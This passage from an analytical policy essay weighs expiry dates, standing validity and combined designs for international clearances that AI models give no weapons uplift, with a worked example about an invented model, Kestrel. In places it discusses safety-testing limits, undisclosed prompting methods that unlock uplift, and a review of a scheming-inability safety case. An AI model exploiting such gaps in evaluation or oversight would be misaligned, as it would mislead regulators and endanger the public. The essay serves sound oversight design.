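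The authority should also re-test some clearances at random. If it re-tests only the models it suspects, it cannot tell how many false clearances its surveillance has missed. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.3, clearances have no end date, and random re-tests find that 10% are false. Setting $\lambda/(\lambda+\delta)$ equal to 0.1 gives $\delta = 2.7$ a year, so surveillance takes about four and a half months on average to detect a false clearance.

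## The cases for expiry, for standing validity and for combining them

In theory, a short validity period helps most when false clearances take a long time to discover. But this calculation leaves out how people behave. Developers may resist a re-test, evaluators may run out of time, and governments may disagree about whether a clearance has ended. Much of the debate over expiry versus standing validity is about these problems.

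### The case for expiry

Under standing validity, anyone who doubts a clearance has to find evidence against it, usually with the developer's cooperation. Companies give access voluntarily, so evaluators "have to stay on their good side", as Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, says in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Chan blames short testing windows and limited access on the same problem. An expiry date would give evaluators more leverage, because a developer that needed a new clearance by 1 June would lose by stalling. This is an inference from sectors such as medical devices, since no general-purpose AI model has yet needed a renewal to stay on sale.

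A developer could still offer the weakest evidence the rules allow or hire a lenient assessor. The authority would therefore have to choose the evaluator and decide what counts as a renewal.

Expiry also avoids treating silence as evidence of safety. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative wants regulators to state how long each evaluation remains valid, a period it calls the validity horizon. It considers an evaluation of a model with fixed parameters valid until the next update. That is too long for weapons uplift because elicitation can improve while the model stays the same.

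The third argument is political. If a treaty required states to vote before reopening a clearance, the developer's home state could gather allies and block the vote. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which lifted United Nations sanctions in return for limits on Iran's nuclear programme, avoided this problem through *snapback*. Any participant could notify the Security Council of "significant non-performance", and the Council then had 30 days to vote on a resolution to continue the relief. The sanctions returned unless the resolution passed, so the states that wanted to keep the relief had to win the vote.

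France, Germany and the United Kingdom gave notice on 28 August 2025. The resolution to continue Iran's sanctions relief needed nine votes and got four (Mishra, *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*, 2025). Relief with an end date would lapse without anyone having to give notice.

An automatic rule such as snapback removes the need for a vote, but states can still refuse to accept the result. The UN Secretariat treats the sanctions on Iran as back in force since 27 September 2025, while Russia and China say that nobody validly triggered snapback. The United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum* describes the permanent members as still divided in June 2026. The United States complained that two members were blocking a report from the committee that oversees the sanctions.

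A calendar date should leave less room for dispute than a phrase like "significant non-performance". The Iran deal also had a date, but the UN framework was due to end in October 2025, so the remaining restrictions would have lapsed if nobody had acted. Under a weapons ban, inaction should cause the permission to lapse instead.

### The case for standing validity

Time alone does not change a model, so if the model, prompts and data stay fixed, its evaluation result might stay valid for a long time. *Version Drift*, from the newsletter tairc, argues that an evaluation loses its value when the system in use no longer matches the one evaluators tested, and that a monthly rerun "can become paperwork without insight".

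The newsletter mostly covers tasks such as summarising documents, where an institution can hold constant nearly everything that affects the result. Uplift findings also depend on the skills of a model's users and the tools that outsiders build, which nobody can hold constant. The newsletter recommends scheduled monitoring as well as tests after each change, so its objection is to one universal expiry date rather than to dates in general.

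A stronger objection to expiry is that re-tests take experts away from new models. Some testers told Axios that they now get days instead of weeks to study a model before release. Miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* reports that METR had access to GPT-5 for four weeks before its August 2025 release and spent three of them on active work.

Even reading a safety argument takes time. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes a review by six people who each worked about one day a week for three months, or about four person-months in total. If 40 clearances came up for renewal twice a year and each renewal needed that much work, the 80 reviews would occupy about 27 people full time, not counting any testing. *Frontier AI Auditing* puts the lightest kind of audit at very roughly \$300,000 to \$600,000, so 80 would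 cost \$24 million to \$48 million a year. Large AI companies could afford that, but they could not quickly train enough reviewers.

This is a good reason to avoid very short validity periods for tests that need experts, but a weaker reason to reject end dates altogether. Poor access also causes part of the shortage. Testers often share one connection to a model, with a cap on its use, and an authority with legal powers could require better access.

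Renewals can also become formalities. Many American states passed sunset laws, under which a government agency closes on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* suggests that the early reviews removed some low-value agencies, but that the surviving agencies then learned how to pass them. By the 1990s several states had repealed their laws or replaced them with milder audits.

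Applying this to AI means inferring from a very different field. Legislators were judging whether an agency was worth having, whereas an uplift trial can produce a result nobody wanted. But officials who have renewed a popular model four times may not examine it closely the fifth time. It would help to follow tairc and combine a fixed set of questions, to show whether known behaviour has changed, with a changing set, to catch new risks.

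Developers and their customers also want to plan ahead. Medical-device manufacturers have made this case most forcefully. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025), a 2023 white paper from industry associations, led by Germany's BVMed, made ending the EU's five-year limit a key demand. A hospital that builds its records system on an AI model would also worry about an end date, but it could prepare for a known date more easily than for a sudden revocation. Standing validity can also be hard to plan around, and Baker McKenzie notes that the EU proposal does not define how often "periodic" reviews would occur.

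*AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes standing validity for high-risk AI, under which permission continues unless an authority suspends or revokes it on one of four grounds: a material incident, inaccurate or incomplete evidence, a change beyond the approved scope, or a new threshold set by regulators. The discovery of a better prompting method doesn't fit neatly under any of these. The authority would have to argue that the original evidence was "incomplete", and the developer could reply that it was complete when the testers collected it. A list of triggers for weapons uplift should therefore explicitly include new elicitation results.

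### What the choice depends on

The choice between expiry and standing validity depends most on how fast a finding ages. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) describes evidence as losing strength until it falls below the minimum a decision needs. In a stable setting, a simple classifier might keep its approval for years, while an AI agent in a changing market might need re-certification within weeks. Tests of dangerous skills have aged quickly before. LAB-Bench came out in July 2024, and by September OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on its questions about correcting laboratory instructions, close to human experts' score of 79%, according to Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*.

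In the same article, from early 2025, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research predicted that "inability arguments will fail over the next year". He meant arguments that a model is safe because it cannot do dangerous things. In biology, the Scale AI trial that summer supported his prediction for computer tasks, but the Active Site trial did not support it for laboratory work.

The need for an end date also depends on how quickly a false clearance would be discovered. That should happen sooner for cyberattacks than for biological weapons, so a biological clearance needs an end date more, even if it goes out of date more slowly.

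The time needed for a re-test limits how short a clearance period can be. AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, says that at least 20 business days are often necessary for a substantially new system, as miclchen notes. If a renewal took that long and the clearance lasted three months, evaluators would be testing the model for about a third of that time.

It also matters whether the developer can undo a release. An authority can tolerate some delay in discovering a false clearance for a hosted model, but not for an open-weight one.

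An international agreement would also have to give someone the power to end a clearance. The developer's home state has the easiest access to the model and the strongest reason to delay. In aviation, other states can protect themselves by closing their airspace to a suspect aircraft. That would not work well for weapons uplift, because someone could use the model in a country that still permits it and attack people in a country that does not. An end date agreed in advance would bind the home state too. It would not settle the separate legal questions of whether foreign inspectors could enter a developer's premises to run the re-test and whether a state would be liable for harm done with a model it had wrongly cleared.

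### Ways to combine the rules

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that assurance should remain valid only while its assumptions hold. An authority could downgrade a certificate automatically when something material changes, give it an end date, or combine the two in several ways.

The evidence can have a shorter life than the clearance, as with website certificates. For example, a clearance might last two years, the red-teaming behind it six months, and the benchmark results one month. As in Srivastava's method, a developer that let any of the evidence expire would lose the clearance until someone repeated the test. *Frontier AI Auditing* sets out a similar schedule for audits, with yearly or half-yearly reviews of how a company is run, further ones after events such as releases, and continuous automated monitoring of a system's behaviour. The risk is that officials come to rely on the cheapest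 test and miss whatever it does not measure.

The clearance can also state in advance what would invalidate it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that a safety argument explain what observed behaviour would make it invalid. A clearance for biology might fail if independent testers, using any method, got the model above a stated score on a named test. Officials would then not have to decide how much evidence was enough while the developer lobbied them. These conditions would cover only the failures that their drafters had foreseen, so the clearance would also need an end date. A single surprising score can be a mistake, so the immediate response should be mild, such as tighter access while a second group repeats the test.

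Small changes need not restart the process if the authority has approved a range of them beforehand, as under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) for AI-enabled devices. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests something similar for models that keep learning, with automatic re-evaluation if a model moves too far from the version that evaluators tested, but acknowledges that nobody has fully developed the idea. No established measure of that distance tracks weapons uplift, so the approved range would have to be narrow at first.

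A discovery in one country must also reach the others, as warnings about aircraft do. The state of design sends out warnings, and ICAO's *Airworthiness Manual* calls for a state of registry to send its own mandatory information back. A weapons ban would need reporting in both directions, because a foreign evaluator might find the problem first. Each state could have, for example, 72 hours to restrict the model or explain publicly why it had not.

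The aviation duty has a gap that an AI treaty should close. *State of Design Responsibilities on Mandatory Continuing Airworthiness Information (MCAI)* (2022), an ICAO paper presented by Brazil, describes the duty as covering only information that the state of design has found necessary for safety. Manufacturers' other publications, such as service bulletins, reach foreign operators on commercial terms. Boeing issued its warnings about the MD-11 bearing in optional service letters of this kind. An AI treaty could require developers to send their own warnings to every state that relies on a clearance, even if the home state has not judged them serious.

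States would also need to see the same record. *AI Deployment Authorisation* proposes publishing each revocation in a log that anyone could check for tampering. No state could then plausibly claim that it had not heard of a revocation, though the log would not settle a political dispute like the one over Iran.

### A lapse that means "unverified"

When a clearance expires, the authority has learned nothing new about the model, so it would be wrong to record that the model gives uplift or that the state has broken its promise. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, already treats these as separate questions.

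On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran's failures to cooperate amounted to "non-compliance" and that the agency was "not able to verify" that no nuclear material had been diverted, as quoted in the agency's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). The second finding is a statement about missing evidence. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, the United States followed on 22 June, and the agency withdrew its inspectors. Iran then suspended cooperation. The *EU Statement on Agenda item 5f* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), notes that the agency could draw no conclusion for 2025 about material at several of the sites. The agency draws its conclusions year by year, so a good result for 2024 did not carry over.

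An incomplete conclusion can also be routine. For 2024, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 states. For 61 others under the same wider inspection rules, it could conclude this only for the material they had declared. In June 2026 the EEAS said the evaluation of 63 such states was still under way, without accusing them of anything.

An expired uplift clearance could work the same way. The model's status would become "unverified", the developer would restrict access to vetted customers, and a re-test would begin. The state would breach the ban only if it left the model open to the public after the lapse, or kept permitting the model after a finding of material uplift. Governments should find this easier to accept, because a lapse would not require them to admit fault.

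However, a developer that expected to fail the re-test might prefer to stay unverified for as long as possible and keep its vetted customers. Unverified status therefore needs its own time limit. For example, after six months without a re-test, the authority could treat the model as if it gave material uplift.

### One model over two years

Suppose a state clears Kestrel, an invented model that runs on its developer's servers, after finding that it gives novices no material uplift in biology. Over the next two years:

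- In month 3 the developer retrains Kestrel to write better prose, which does not affect uplift.
- In month 8 the developer wants to connect it to specialised biology software. With those tools, Kestrel gives material uplift.
- In month 13 a few users find a way of prompting it that gives material uplift even without the tools. Researchers discover the method independently and publish it in month 15.
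- Month 24 is the end date of a two-year clearance.

The table compares four rules. Under the two expiry rules, nobody reviews the clearance between end dates. Under standing validity, a new tool or published elicitation result triggers a review, and the clearance stays in force while published results are under review. The combined design has a two-year clearance, monthly benchmarks, red-teaming every six months, an approved range of changes and stated failure conditions. The developer must have any change outside the approved range tested before release. The comparison assumes that all re-tests give the right answer and finish on time.

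| Event | Two-year expiry | Six-month expiry | Standing validity with triggers | Combined design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0: clearance | Valid to month 24 | Valid to month 6 | No end date | Valid to month 24 while its evidence is current |
| Month 3: minor update | No action | No action | An official confirms that the clearance carries over | Quick tests show that the update is within the approved range |
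| Month 8: new tools | No action | Re-test in month 12 finds uplift; developer removes the tools | Re-test before release finds uplift; the tools stay off | Re-test before release finds uplift; the tools stay off |
| Month 15: published elicitation gain | No action | Re-test in month 18 finds uplift; clearance ends | Review begins; clearance ends in month 17 | Public access stops at once; re-test confirms uplift in month 17 |
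| Month 24: end date | Re-test finds uplift; clearance ends | Already ended | Already ended | Already ended |
| Time a false clearance stands | 16 months | 9 months | 4 months | 2 months |
| Expert tests after the first | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

The nine months under six-month expiry come from two separate periods, months 8 to 12 and months 13 to 18. For the combined design, the count stops when public access ends. That design leaves a false clearance standing for the shortest time but needs the most expert work, because evaluators repeat the red-teaming in months 6 and 12 and also respond to the two triggers.

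Standing validity does well here because the developer reported the tools and somebody published the prompting method. If everyone who knew the method had kept it secret, nothing would have reopened the standing clearance, which by month 24 would have been false for 11 months with no review due. Under six-month expiry or the combined design, evaluators would have had a chance to find the method in month 18, five months after the clearance became false. But they would have had to discover it themselves, and if they had missed it, they would have renewed a false clearance.

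The result also changes if the developer decides that the tools are too minor to report. A false clearance then stands for nine months under standing validity, from month 8 until month 17. Under the combined design it stands for six months, because the red-teaming in month 12 detects the tools, provided that evaluators test the service the public uses.

### If Kestrel had been an open-weight model

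If the developer had published Kestrel's parameters in month 0, anyone could have added the biology software without asking. The authority could still have ended the clearance on the dates in the table, but downloaded copies would have kept working, because nothing enforces an end date on them the way browsers enforce one on website certificates.

A lapse would still require law-abiding websites and cloud companies to stop offering Kestrel. That would make the model less convenient to use, mainly for people who did not already have a copy.

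Expiry would also put less pressure on a developer that has given the model's parameters away, because it may lose nothing when the clearance ends and may have stopped working on the model. A company that sells access loses income when the clearance ends, so it has a reason to pay for a re-test. The authority could collect the cost of later re-tests before release.

It could not deal with irreversibility that way. If evaluators will vouch for a model for only six months, their finding cannot support a release that will last for years. Before clearing an open-weight model, an authority should therefore ask evaluators how long they expect the finding to hold, and refuse clearance if that is much shorter than the time people are likely to keep using the copies.
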